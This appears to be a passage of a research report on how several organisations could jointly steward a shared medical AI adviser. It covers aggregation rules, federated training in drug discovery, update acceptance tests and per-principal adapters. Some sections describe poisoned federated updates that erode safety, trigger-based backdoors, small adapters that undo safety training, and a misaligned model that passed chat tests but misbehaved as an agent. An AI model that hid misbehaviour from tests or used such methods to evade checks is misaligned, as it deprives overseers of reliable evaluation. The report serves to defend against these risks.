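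Ranking produced larger differences, but they didn't consistently favour the adaptive rule. With a reward that gave more credit for placing the most popular answers correctly, the adaptive rule had the highest average score across countries, at 0.61, compared with 0.58 for plain averaging. For the worst-served country, plain averaging scored higher, at 0.47 to 0.45. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's score for the worst-served country, but its results table lists that figure as the average for all countries.

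### A larger test of adaptive weights

In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) raised the threshold for switching to the plain average to 0.99, so the adaptive weights applied for most of training. They also added two models (Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B) and a survey of Americans in which the principals were demographic groups, such as Protestants, conservatives and people earning over $100,000.

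The next table shows ranking scores for whichever group each model served worst. A perfect ranking scores 1.

| Survey | Model | Original model | Average | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Gemma-2-2B | 0.434 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Countries | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.351 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Countries | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| US groups | Gemma-2-2B | 0.255 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
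| US groups | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.231 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| US groups | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.218 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

The paper's headline result is that adaptive weighting improved the worst-served country's score by up to 28% over averaging. In the first row, the score was 0.461 with adaptive weighting and 0.359 with averaging. But the original Gemma model had already scored 0.434. Before the reinforcement learning, Srewa and colleagues trained Gemma on the most common answer to each question, which lowered the score to 0.329. Much of the 28% gain therefore reversed damage from that earlier training. A country deciding whether to join would care more about the gain over the original model, which was about 6%.

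Other gains were smaller. For ranking on the US survey, adaptive weighting improved on averaging by 2% to 10%. When Gemma and Llama predicted the popularity of answers, adaptive weighting improved the worst-served group's score by 2% to 4%. The US ranking scores themselves were also low. Random guessing would average 0.25 on a question with four options, so the models may have learned little about how the worst-served groups would rank the answers.

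In four of the six rows, the worst-served group did worse under the minimum rule than under adaptive weighting. This may be because the steward applied the minimum to each answer separately. Protecting every principal on every answer can leave all of them worse off overall, as in the example about cancer questions and painkillers. Adaptive weighting uses a group's record over many questions, so it can make up for a group's loss on one question with a gain on another.

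Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, was the main exception to the adaptive rule's success when it predicted how popular answers would be with the US groups. Its average score across groups was 0.780 with adaptive weighting and 0.823 with the minimum. Srewa and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

The groups in these experiments do disagree about what a single response should be, but probably only mildly. After adaptive training, Gemma's predictions scored between 0.88 and 0.89 for all eight countries that the paper examines individually, including Nigeria, Germany and India. One set of predictions could hardly suit them all so well if their views were far apart. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier paper that the international survey may be relatively easy to align across groups.

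The groups were also simulated. Few countries had answered every question, so another small model predicted each group's views, and those predictions were the targets for both training and testing. The simulated groups always scored honestly, whereas an insurer could choose its scores strategically. An insurer's view of expensive treatments might also differ more from a hospital group's than most countries' views differ from each other.

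### Gaining weight by scoring everything low

The adaptive rule gives more weight to a principal that reports low scores, whether the model has served that principal badly or the principal is lying. If a principal subtracts 0.1 from every score it reports, its preferences between answers look the same, but its weight relative to each of the others rises by a factor of about 2.7.

The insurer can't subtract anything from its score of 0 for the costly treatment (T), but it can halve all its scores. It would then report 0 for T, 0.45 for the cheaper treatment (C) and 0.25 for setting out both (B). The following results come from applying the 2026 version of the rule to the three organisations until the adviser's behaviour settles, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model:

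| Insurer's scores | T | C | B | Insurer's true valuation | Hospital group's true valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3% | 0% | 97% | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Halved | 0% | 22% | 78% | 0.59 | 0.39 |

When everyone is honest, the adaptive rule produces the compromise almost every time. When the insurer lies, it gets its favourite answer for about a fifth of patients, at the expense of the other two parties. It can do this without knowing anything about their scores, and they could retaliate in the same way.

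Halving the scores would have weakened the insurer under a plain average, but under the adaptive rule the extra weight more than makes up for that. So a steward that wants to compensate principals for past losses should first fix each principal's scale on an agreed set of prompts. It should also include some old answers, unlabelled, in later rounds and check that their scores haven't fallen. A principal could still report false preferences from the start, but it couldn't gain weight by becoming harsher over time.

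### Ten drug companies and a shared trunk

In MELLODDY, a three-year European project, ten competing drug companies jointly trained models to predict how small molecules would behave in laboratory tests. According to the project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), their data covered more than 21 million molecules and 2.6 billion measurements. The companies regarded the data as trade secrets, and patents didn't yet protect most of it.

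Oldenhof and colleagues describe how the companies divided each model in two. The first part, the trunk, turned a description of a molecule into a set of general features. The second part, the head, used those features to predict the results of a company's own tests. All ten companies trained the trunk together, but each kept its head private. This hid what each company was testing for from the server, and a company could adapt its head without affecting the others.

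The companies combined their updates to the trunk at every training step, which avoids the drift that comes from long periods of separate training. Before sending an update, each company added random numbers that cancelled out in the total. For example, if one company added 7 to a value and another subtracted 7, neither value would be readable by itself but their sum would be correct. The companies also added a number known only to them, so the server couldn't read the sum either.

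This protection depended on every company taking part in every round. If one left partway through, a rival could compare the totals before and after its departure and work out what it had contributed. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a contractual rule that companies may join or leave only in groups. That rule would be hard to apply to a model shared by a handful of organisations, where the most likely change may be a single organisation leaving.

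By default, every data point counted equally, so companies with more data had more influence on the trunk. The project also tried schemes that made the companies' contributions more equal, but the default produced a better shared model. Companies that all want accuracy have good reason to accept that result. Under the same rule, an insurer with millions of claims could dominate the medical adviser, and no measure of accuracy would show whether the insurer should have that much influence.

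Decisions about the platform required broad agreement. An outside firm audited its security, each company's experts reviewed the findings and the code, and all the partners signed off. After that, at least three drug companies had to check every code change for security problems before it went live. The companies also agreed on a manual for preparing their data. These rules protected trade secrets and kept the data compatible, but the companies didn't have to agree on what the model should value.

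### How much did the companies gain?

All ten companies improved their predictions. Oldenhof and colleagues report that the shared models typically closed 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one when classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% when estimating the strength of their effects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a later review, gives the companies' original classification scores as 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Closing 4% of the gap would raise a score from 0.7 to 0.712.

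The review calls the improvements modest, which seems fair. The shared models were also better at making confident predictions about unfamiliar kinds of molecules, with a typical gain of 10% according to Oldenhof and colleagues and 12% according to the review. Gains were markedly larger for tests of safety and of how the body processes a drug. More data kept helping, but by less and less. Small gains may still be valuable in drug discovery, where about 90% of the candidates that reach clinical trials fail. The whole project's computing budget for the third year was about $1.2 million, which is little for ten large companies.

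The companies could also protect themselves if the shared model did worse on a particular test. An option called model fusion let each company compare its own models with the shared ones and choose the best for each task, so it lost little from a poor joint result beyond the effort of taking part. The hospital group can't do this for the patient's question, because if it replaced the shared adviser's answer with its own, it would no longer have a shared adviser.

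The private heads prevented much of the potential conflict. Even when two companies had tested molecules on the same biological target, the project treated their tests as separate tasks, because the companies rarely used the same methods. Different heads could therefore be trained on results that seemed to contradict each other. The platform also allowed companies to share a head for tests they had in common, such as standard safety tests run by outside laboratories. For these, a company could reasonably expect the others' data to be informative about its own results.

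Oldenhof and colleagues assumed that the companies would follow the rules but might try to learn each other's secrets. They saw no real incentive for sabotage, because corrupting the training would hurt the saboteur's own accuracy more than its rivals'. Dorner and colleagues' analysis suggests that a saboteur might still benefit if it corrected for the errors it introduced and kept the better version for itself. The encryption would also make a saboteur hard to identify, since nobody could inspect its update separately. An insurer that wanted to change the adviser's recommendations wouldn't regard the result as damage.

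### Five companies and one protein model

The AI Structural Biology Network has gone further and produced a whole model that its members share. Its first project was to fine-tune OpenFold3. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson were the founding members, and Astex Pharmaceuticals, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined them in October 2025 (Apheris, *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors*, 2025). The AlQuraishi Lab at Columbia University worked with them.

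The companies had a strong reason to cooperate. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the main public archive holds more than 240,000 protein structures, but only about 10,600 of them contain an approved or experimental drug. The five companies contributed 20,167 private structures, which roughly tripled the data most relevant to their work.

Apheris, which ran the project, combined the companies' updates every ten steps because the updates were too large to send more often. It waited for every company to finish each round before starting the next, so that companies with faster systems wouldn't have more influence. Each company also had 16 of the 80 processors.

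Because each round waited for every company, any one of them could delay the training. If one company took 24 seconds longer than the rest in every round, 100 rounds would take an extra 40 minutes. If one company's system failed, training stopped for all of them. Apheris therefore admitted a company to a training cycle only after it had completed its security approvals and tested its equipment. A company that wasn't ready waited for the next cycle. Rivals with conflicting goals would need a firmer rule, because one that disliked the direction of training could stop it by claiming a technical fault.

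Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports gains on 1,056 structures that the companies had held back for testing. The share of high-quality predictions of how a molecule meets a protein rose from 35.6% to 52.1%, and the share of molecules placed in the correct position rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. The shared model beat the best public model tested by 10 or 11 percentage points on these measures.

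By the measure that MELLODDY used, the OpenFold3 project closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect predictions. The two results aren't directly comparable, because MELLODDY's baseline was models that the companies had trained on their own private data, while OpenFold3's was a public model. The joint model also beat every version fine-tuned on a single company's data, which matters more to a company deciding whether to share. These figures come from the operator, but the test used the companies' real private structures, so it measured something they cared about.

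Apheris, which describes its role as neutral, provides the software and helps the companies agree on plans and contracts. Each company chooses which projects to join and which computations may run on its data, and the companies that take part in a project own the resulting weights. A company therefore controls what it contributes and has a share in the result, but it has no separate right to steer the model towards its own goals.

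The companies had to agree on technical standards before training began. They had prepared their structures in different ways, so their scientists worked out a common format, quality thresholds and rules for keeping test data separate. They resolved inconsistencies through technical discussions and tests at each company. But the hospital group and the insurer would repeat their original dispute if they tried to agree on which medical answers were good enough to train on.

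The network has since grown to nine companies. In its next project, AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are training a model to predict how strongly molecules bind to proteins. Here too, the companies can compare the model's predictions with laboratory results.

### Rivals who agree on the right answer

Other drug companies are trying different arrangements. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes Eli Lilly's TuneLab, which gives other companies access to some of Lilly's models in return for letting Lilly train those models on their data. It also describes FAITE, a pilot in which five companies are testing federated learning on antibodies and other biologic drugs. Amgen, one of the five, sees differences in how companies run their experiments as a serious obstacle. Such differences can make joint training difficult even when all the companies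 want the same predictions.

In all of these projects, a company that helps improve the shared model also helps its commercial rivals find drugs, and it risks exposing valuable research. The companies have shown that encryption, contracts and private computing can make this acceptable. But none of the projects required the companies to choose between conflicting values, so their success is weak evidence that a hospital group and an insurer could share a medical adviser.

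After the OpenFold3 project, each company could test the shared model on its own private structures and compare it with the model it already used. A version that predicted structures better was likely to pass at several companies. But if the hospital group and the insurer each tested a new version of the adviser against their own preferences, a version that recommended the costly treatment more often would pass one test and fail the other.

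## How can an update be checked before it is accepted?

An acceptance test is a set of checks that an update must pass before it enters the shared model. If the hospital group and the insurer could each reject any update that went against its preferences, what the adviser says about the two treatments could never change. The principals should therefore use an aggregation rule to settle disputed answers, then test whether the adviser gives those answers. Other tests can cover things nobody has a reason to oppose, such as accurate discharge letters or correctly sorted claims.

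### From proposal to release

Suppose the insurer wants to train the adviser to answer questions about claims. The steward could handle the update as follows:

1. Record where the update came from, including the principal, the exact version it started from, the training settings and at least a description of the data.
2. Train or merge the update on a copy, so that patients keep the current version if something goes wrong.
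3. Run every principal's tests and a common safety suite on both versions.
4. Compare the results with margins that the principals agreed in advance.
5. Release the new version in stages.
6. Keep the old version and everything needed to restore it.

The insurer's own test is not enough to check an update. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that a good score on the new task doesn't show that the model's safety training has survived.

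The principals could borrow a rule that *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) proposes for medical software. An update is acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than an agreed margin worse on any other. Under this rule, the insurer's update would have to improve the answers about claims and lose no more than, say, two points on anyone else's tests. If the principals set the margins after seeing the results, each would know which margin would let its own update through.

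A staged release can reveal faults that are too rare for the tests to catch. The steward could first have clinicians read the new version's answers without showing them to patients, and then give the new version to a random 1% of patients. If the adviser has a million conversations a day, the new version would handle about 10,000 of them, and a fault that occurs once in 2,000 conversations would turn up about five times on the first day. Somebody still has to notice the fault, and patients may not recognise bad medical advice.

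### How many test questions are enough?

Suppose the current version answers 90% of the hospital group's questions correctly and the new version answers 88%. If each version gets its own random set of questions, the number of questions needed per version is about

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.02² ≈ 3,000

The value 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the two-point loss (the test's power). Detecting a one-point loss would take about four times as many questions.

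Giving both versions the same questions reduces the number needed. A hard question tends to lower both scores, so it adds little noise to the difference between them. Suppose the new version gets 4% of the questions wrong that the old one got right, and 2% right that the old one got wrong. About 920 questions are then enough to detect the net drop of 2 points. Miller (2024) recommends paired comparisons wherever they are practical in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Asking each question several times also helps. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once cuts the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

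Related questions add less information than the same number of independent ones. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the true uncertainty was about three times what a calculation treating the questions as independent gave. A hospital group that turned 300 questions into 3,000 by rewording them might gain very little information.

It is safer for the steward to accept an update only if the largest plausible loss is within the margin. A test that finds no significant loss isn't enough, since a very short test hardly ever finds one. Suppose the new version scores half a point lower on the hospital group's test, the two versions differ on 6% of questions, and the margin is two points. With 1,000 questions, the steward can be 95% confident that the loss is below 1.8 points, so the update passes. With 300 questions, the loss could be as much as 2.8 points,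 so the update fails.

Requiring an update to pass every test can block good updates when there are many tests. If a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. Raising its chance of passing all ten to 80% would take about twice as many questions in each test.

Checking for severe failures requires even larger tests. If the adviser handles 300 dangerous requests without a mistake, the steward can rule out only failure rates above about 1%.

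### Changes that tests can miss

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applied similar methods to changes in a model's general tendencies. Kaplan trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that was subtly harmful. The main test used 30 questions, each worded six ways, to check whether the model would seek more resources or influence than its task required. Kaplan also gave every version the test twice to see how much the scores varied when nothing had changed.

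When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the test could reliably detect a change of about three points. A version trained on 75% harmful answers scored only 1.2 points below one trained on correct answers alone, so it would have passed. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower and gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% when reasoning was on. A steward should test an update under every setting that the principals might use, including the cheapest.

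Like Domingues and colleagues, Kaplan found that a single score can hide changes. In a preliminary run, two of seven tendencies clearly shifted while the overall score didn't change.

### Small losses add up

If the steward compares each update only with the previous version and allows a one-point loss each time, ten updates could lower a score from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule. Feng and colleagues call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug may only have to be nearly as good as the last. In their simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval policies.

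Comparing every update with the original version limits the total decline, but it allows later updates to undo improvements. If the score had risen from 90% to 95%, an update that lowered it to 89% could still pass. The steward should therefore compare each update with both the latest version and a fixed reference version, which the principals replace only by agreement.

Mistaken approvals also accumulate. If an update that just exceeds the margin has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a principal that submitted twenty such updates would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Feng and colleagues designed policies that control the rate of bad approvals over the whole sequence, and these reduced bio-creep without blocking many more good updates. A simpler approach would limit each principal's total chance of a mistaken approval to 5% a year. A principal that planned five submissions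 would then have each one tested at the 1% level, which takes about 60% more questions than testing at the 5% level.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data stay the same over time. Treatments and patients' questions change, so the steward will need new test questions and should also run the reference version on them.

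### Averages that resist outliers

In federated learning, updates can arrive every few minutes, too often to run a full set of tests on each one. The steward can instead combine them in a way that limits the effect of any one update, such as by taking the median. Suppose five principals want to change a weight by 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4. The mean is 0.1 and the median is 0.2. If the fifth principal sent −40 instead, the mean would fall to −7.8, but the median would still be 0.2. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that no weighted average can withstand even one arbitrarily bad update.

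*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two alternatives. The coordinate median takes the middle value for each weight. The trimmed mean removes an equal share of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. In the example, the trimmed mean also gives 0.2 when one value is removed at each end.

Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum, which selects one principal's entire update. In the version that *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) describes, the steward decides how many bad updates to guard against. For each update, the steward ignores that number of the updates farthest from it and adds up the squared distances to the rest. The steward then chooses the update with the smallest total. In the example, Krum would choose one of the updates of 0.2 if the steward were guarding against one bad update.

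These rules have the same weakness as fines based on distance from the average, because the fifth principal may be an honest insurer that disagrees with the other four. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that no robust rule can avoid this, where a robust rule is one whose squared error is at most a fixed multiple of the variance among the honest updates. Suppose the steward wants protection against one attacker, and four of five principals send identical updates. Those four could be the honest ones, in which case the variance is zero and the rule must return exactly what they sent. The rule must therefore ignore the fifth principal, even if that principal is honest. Protection against two attackers would mean ignoring two dissenters whenever the other three send identical updates.

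Yin and colleagues assume that all honest parties' data come from the same distribution, which isn't true of a hospital group and an insurer. *LEAN* (2026) describes such rules' sensitivity to legitimate differences in data as a critical weakness, and avoids the problem by assuming that every participant is honest.

Measures that protect principals' fairness or privacy can make honest dissenters look even more suspicious. Some fairness schemes enlarge the updates of participants whom the model serves badly. According to *FUSE* (2026), a filter that removes unusually large updates then suppresses the participants the scheme was meant to help. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes how noise added for privacy can make honest updates about rare cases overlap more with hostile ones.

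For the medical adviser, the steward could therefore use each update's distance from the others only to decide which to examine first, and use tests of the model's behaviour to decide which to accept.

### Harmful updates

An update can also be harmful without being an outlier. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) and *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) each simulated ten participants, three of which trained on unsafe answers. Both experiments used the same public sources of ordinary and unsafe conversations. The table shows the share of responses to harmful requests that an automated judge rated safe.

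| | Ye and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Tao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All participants honest | 66.2% | 75.8% |
| Three harmful, plain averaging | 26.0% | 14.8% |
| Three harmful, trimmed mean | 26.4% | 11.4% |
| Three harmful, Krum or a variant | 27.9% | 20.6% |
| Three harmful, best new defence | 84.2% | 77.1% |

The older defences sometimes did better on a cruder measure based on matching phrases. The largest gain Ye and colleagues recorded was 15 points, which still left the model far less safe than honest training did. They think these defences fail because learning to answer harmful requests in detail is similar to learning to answer ordinary ones in detail, so both change the weights in similar ways.

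Their own defence repairs the merged model without looking for the source of the problem. The steward trains it on 1,000 further examples, in which another language model gives helpful answers to ordinary requests and safe answers to harmful ones. This training barely changed the model's helpfulness. But as with supervised replay, whoever writes the examples gains influence over disputed answers.

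Tao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labelled examples to recognise harmful updates from changes in the first layer of each participant's adapter, and gave suspicious participants less weight. The labels are probably why this worked, since Ye and colleagues had seen no clear clusters when they compared updates with one another. But the training examples came from the same datasets that later supplied the harmful updates, and a real steward wouldn't know what harmful data to expect. The classifier also needs retraining for each new model, and it assumes that every adapter starts from the same random values. The version that usually worked best relies on each participant to train a second adapter just for inspection, which a dishonest participant might not do faithfully.

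A fixed classifier can also become outdated as the participants move on to new tasks. In *Safe-FCL*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) retrain the classifier for each task while limiting how much it forgets. After three tasks, the judge rated 87.6% of the model's responses safe, compared with 83.4% for the best version of Tao and colleagues' method. After four tasks, the gap was less than one percentage point. *Safe-FCL* does not test its method against participants who adapt to the classifier or work together.

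A harmful update may be unintentional. *FedDetox* (2026) studies participants who pass on toxic content without knowing that it is in their data. It also warns that some deliberate attacks affect the model only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, leaving its general performance intact. Ordinary tests can miss these attacks, as they missed conditional misalignment. This is another reason to include test prompts modelled on each principal's training data.

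### Hidden updates and hidden tests

If the principals encrypt their updates to protect their data, the steward can't calculate a median or run a classifier on individual updates. It can test the combined model and reject the whole batch, but it won't know whose update was at fault. Testing smaller groups would help identify the source, but it could also expose individual updates, as a company's departure could have done in MELLODDY. With only three principals, it would be hard to test smaller groups without exposing someone's update. An independent tester, bound by contract to keep individual updates secret, is probably more practical.

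The tests also need some secrecy. If the insurer could read the hospital group's 1,000 questions, it could train the adviser to answer them well while its advice on other questions got worse. Repeated use weakens even a secret test. If a principal submitted twenty equally good versions, each with a true accuracy of 90%, the best would score about 1.8 points too high by chance on a test of 1,000 questions. The steward could let principals practise on a published set and draw new questions for the final decision.

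New questions don't help if they are too similar to the old ones. Kaplan describes research from 2025 in which extra safety training on chat prompts made a misaligned model look safe in chat tests, but the model still misbehaved when acting as an agent. The adviser's tests should therefore include the tools that patients and staff will use and the long conversations they will have.

Secrecy also makes it easier for a principal to write a test that its rivals' updates can never pass. An independent reviewer should therefore read the questions, and the current version of the model should be able to pass the test.

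### Undoing an update

The steward needs a reliable record of versions. A model's name isn't enough, because developers sometimes change a model without renaming it. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A fingerprint computed from the model's weights identifies a version more reliably.

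*Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) adapts Git, which most programmers use to track changes to code, to model weights. Contributors can work on separate branches and merge them later. If two branches change the same group of weights, the user can keep either change, discard both or average them. The system stores only what has changed, so a LoRA update to a model with three billion weights took 0.27 GB, compared with 11.4 GB for a full copy, though saving it took almost eight minutes instead of just over two. Git-Theta shows which weights changed but not how the model's behaviour changed, so the steward should store the test results with each version.

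The steward can easily reverse the latest update by reloading the previous version, but removing an older one is harder. Suppose the insurer's update produced version 3, and the hospital group and the patients' association then trained versions 4 and 5 on top of it. Returning to version 2 would discard their work too. Subtracting the insurer's changes from version 5 might not remove their effects, and could damage what the others built on them. The steward would have to repeat the later training from version 2, so the principals must keep their data and training settings. If the principals had all trained copies of the same starting model, and the steward had kept their updates separately, it could merge them again without the insurer's.

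Going back to an old version also brings back its faults. If the hospital group's update had corrected a dangerous dose, for example, returning to version 2 would restore the error. The steward should therefore reapply urgent safety fixes and test the result before patients use it.

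## When is it better to keep some weights separate?

A hospital patient and an insurance customer may type the same question about the same condition. The hospital group wants the costly treatment (T), and the insurer wants the cheaper one (C). If the adviser can't tell whether the patient or the customer is asking, no single set of weights can satisfy both organisations. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues point out in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that a varied population needs one compromise policy when the model can't observe each user's type.

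Suppose each organisation had its own adviser. The hospital group would get 1.0 from T, the insurer 0.9 from C and the patients' association 0.6 from T, a total of 2.5. The best shared answer, T, is worth 1.6 in total. Separate advisers would therefore add 0.9, all of which goes to the insurer, and the other two would lose nothing.

This gain depends on each organisation caring only about the answers its own users get. If the hospital group and the insurer both advise the same patient, the patient reads one recommendation for each treatment, which is much like being given both options (B), worth 1.5 in total. If instead each adviser serves a third of all patients and every organisation cares about all of them, the advisers recommend T to two-thirds of patients and C to one-third. This is worth 0.67 to the hospital group, 0.30 to the insurer and 0.50 to the association. The total of 1.47 is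 lower than a shared adviser would achieve with either T or B.

Most organisations probably fall in between. If the insurer puts a share s of its concern on its own patients and spreads the rest over everybody's, it values separate advisers at 0.3 + 0.6s. Once s exceeds a third, it prefers them to a shared adviser that always gives B. The other two organisations prefer separate advisers to that shared adviser even when s is very small.

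In a large enough model, labelling each prompt with its principal can settle any dispute that separate weights can. The advantages of separate weights are practical. One principal's training can't overwrite another's, and a principal can sometimes withdraw its own weights.

### An adapter for each principal

The steward can freeze a common core and train a LoRA adapter for each principal. It then loads only the adapter of the organisation whose user is asking. For a grid of the size described earlier, ten rank-8 adapters would take up about 4% as much storage as the grid. Everyone shares the core's language ability and medical knowledge. When the steward replaces the core, it has to retrain every adapter, because each adapter corrects one particular set of weights.

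Freezing the core does not protect the safety training inside it. The model's behaviour depends on the sum of the core and adapter weights, so if safety training moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.50, an adapter that contributes −0.30 brings the sum back to 0.20. *CSULoRA* (2026) warns that small adapters can substantially change what a model refuses, and *SafeAnchor* (2026) cites research in which as few as 100 adversarial examples undid extensive safety training. Even a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, may be enough. Earlier work used one to produce emergent misalignment, though *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which builds on that work, questions how robust the effect is.

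Private training on harmless tasks seems to do less damage. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for four safety-trained models on tasks such as school mathematics and science questions, then sent the models 1,840 unsafe requests. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the training data, then less common. By the end, both models with eight billion weights were about as safe as before, and only the smallest model, with one billion, had become less safe on average.

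Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found much larger losses when they trained a model on three harmless tasks in a row. In the newer experiment every adapter started from the original model, as it would with one adapter per principal, so losses could not build up from task to task. That may explain the difference, but the measurements are not very reliable. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered unsafe requests with a single letter, and the automated judge rated many of those answers unsafe.

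If the core has no safety training, the model's safety depends on who trains the adapter. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, added specialist adapters to seven models that had only been through pretraining. Harmful requests succeeded 69.8% of the time with adapters trained only on specialist data, and 1.4% when the training data included safety examples. Their repair tool, which translates an unsafe adapter's weights into safer ones, cut the average success rate of harmful requests from about 70% to 13% and kept 88% of the specialist knowledge. The corrections for different fields pointed in almost unrelated directions, so a steward couldn't fix a medical adapter and a legal one with the same patch. The tool also doesn't protect against a principal that designs its adapter to defeat it.

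The steward could also put safety in an adapter that only it controls. In *CLEAR* (2026), a gate scores how risky a prompt is, and the model adds the safety adapter in proportion to that score. Ordinary prompts get almost the same answers as they would from the frozen core. But the gate gets its score by running the prompt through the model, so a principal's adapter could change the score. The steward would have to test the gate with each principal's adapter loaded. It can enforce this arrangement only if it runs the model itself.

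### Grouping principals that agree

The hospital group and the patients' association both prefer T, so they could share an adviser and leave the insurer with its own. The total would then be 2.5 with two advisers, the same as with three.

The steward could look for such groups by measuring how principals affect one another. Wojtowicz and colleagues define one principal's effect on another as the change in the second's welfare when the first's data are added to everyone else's in training. In the earlier VCG example, the hospital group's participation changed the choice from C to T, which lowered the insurer's welfare by 0.9 and raised the association's by 0.3. The steward should repeat the calculation over many prompts before grouping anyone, because the association may side with the insurer on other questions.

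Reward models may not need separate groups. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) simulated 40 participants in four equal groups. The groups differed in whether they preferred elementary or PhD-level answers, and humorous or serious ones. Each participant started from a common reward model, then trained it privately for ten steps. The table shows how often the model picked the answer the participant preferred.

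| Starting model | Before private training | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| One model, trained on pooled comparisons | 50.45% | 52.15% |
| One model per group, trained on pooled comparisons | 92.20% | 91.45% |
| One model, trained by federated averaging | 50.40% | 93.45% |

The federated model started out no better than guessing but ended up outperforming the models built for each group. Kim and colleagues think that federated averaging keeps participants' shared knowledge of how two answers differ, while their opposite views about which is better cancel out. In the medical example, the shared part would learn to recognise that an answer recommends the costly treatment, and a few private steps would teach each principal's copy whether that is good or bad. Pooled training didn't have the same result. The pooled model's reward scores for the two answers differed by about 16 on average, compared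 with about 2.4 for the federated model, so its mistakes were harder to reverse.

The cancellation requires balance between the groups. When two of the groups had 15 members each and the other two had 5 each, the shared model leaned towards the majority, and minority members had more trouble adapting it. The proposed remedy is to sample the groups equally during joint training. If two of the three organisations prefer T to C and the insurer prefers C, the steward would train on the insurer's comparisons twice as often as on either of the others'. Kim (2026), the paper's first author, reports in an earlier dissertation, *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, that a single starting model remained best even with unequal groups. Kim allowed up to 80 private steps, which may explain the difference. Both works study small reward models, and preferences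 about style are simpler than a dispute over treatment.

Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, keep one reward model and give each participant a private list of numbers that describes its preferences. The method works as follows:

1. For each comparison, a participant's computer subtracts the model's internal representation of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one.
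2. A small network turns these differences into the participant's preference vector.
3. Another small network uses the vector to adjust the model's scores for the two answers.
4. The server trains a language model that takes a preference vector as an extra input, using the reward model to judge its answers.

The vectors tend to become uninformative when each participant provides few comparisons. The method counters this by letting participants borrow from others with similar preferences and by pushing different groups' vectors apart. On HH-RLHF, it outperformed methods that learn a single shared preference. The vectors work like detailed labels, so they have the same limits as labels when two principals advise the same patient. They also reduce privacy, because the server groups participants by their average vectors, and its operator can see which rivals want similar things.

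Personal reward models also make better use of comparisons that users disagree on. Shirali and colleagues prove that when one shared model trains directly on comparisons labelled by every type of user, without reward models, any loss that leads to the best average result can learn only from the comparisons on which all types agree. Fitting a reward model for each type makes use of the other comparisons too, but requires more training and storage. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) sets out conditions under which differences between users help by revealing the features that matter to their rewards. Even with every principal's reward model, the steward still needs an aggregation rule to produce a shared answer.

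### Experts that an owner can withdraw

OpenMined's *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* uses arithmetic to explain why contributions to shared weights are hard to withdraw. Both 1 + 6 and 2 + 5 equal 7, so you can't tell from the total which numbers were added. Storing the two numbers side by side would keep them separable.

A mixture-of-experts model does something similar with weights. Each layer contains several parallel blocks, called experts, and a router that decides which of them process each token and how much each contributes to the output. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses this design to let organisations train experts on data they never share. Each organisation takes a copy of a public model, adds an expert beside the public one, and trains only that expert and its entry in the router. Because every expert learns to work with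 the same public model, the steward can combine them without joint training.

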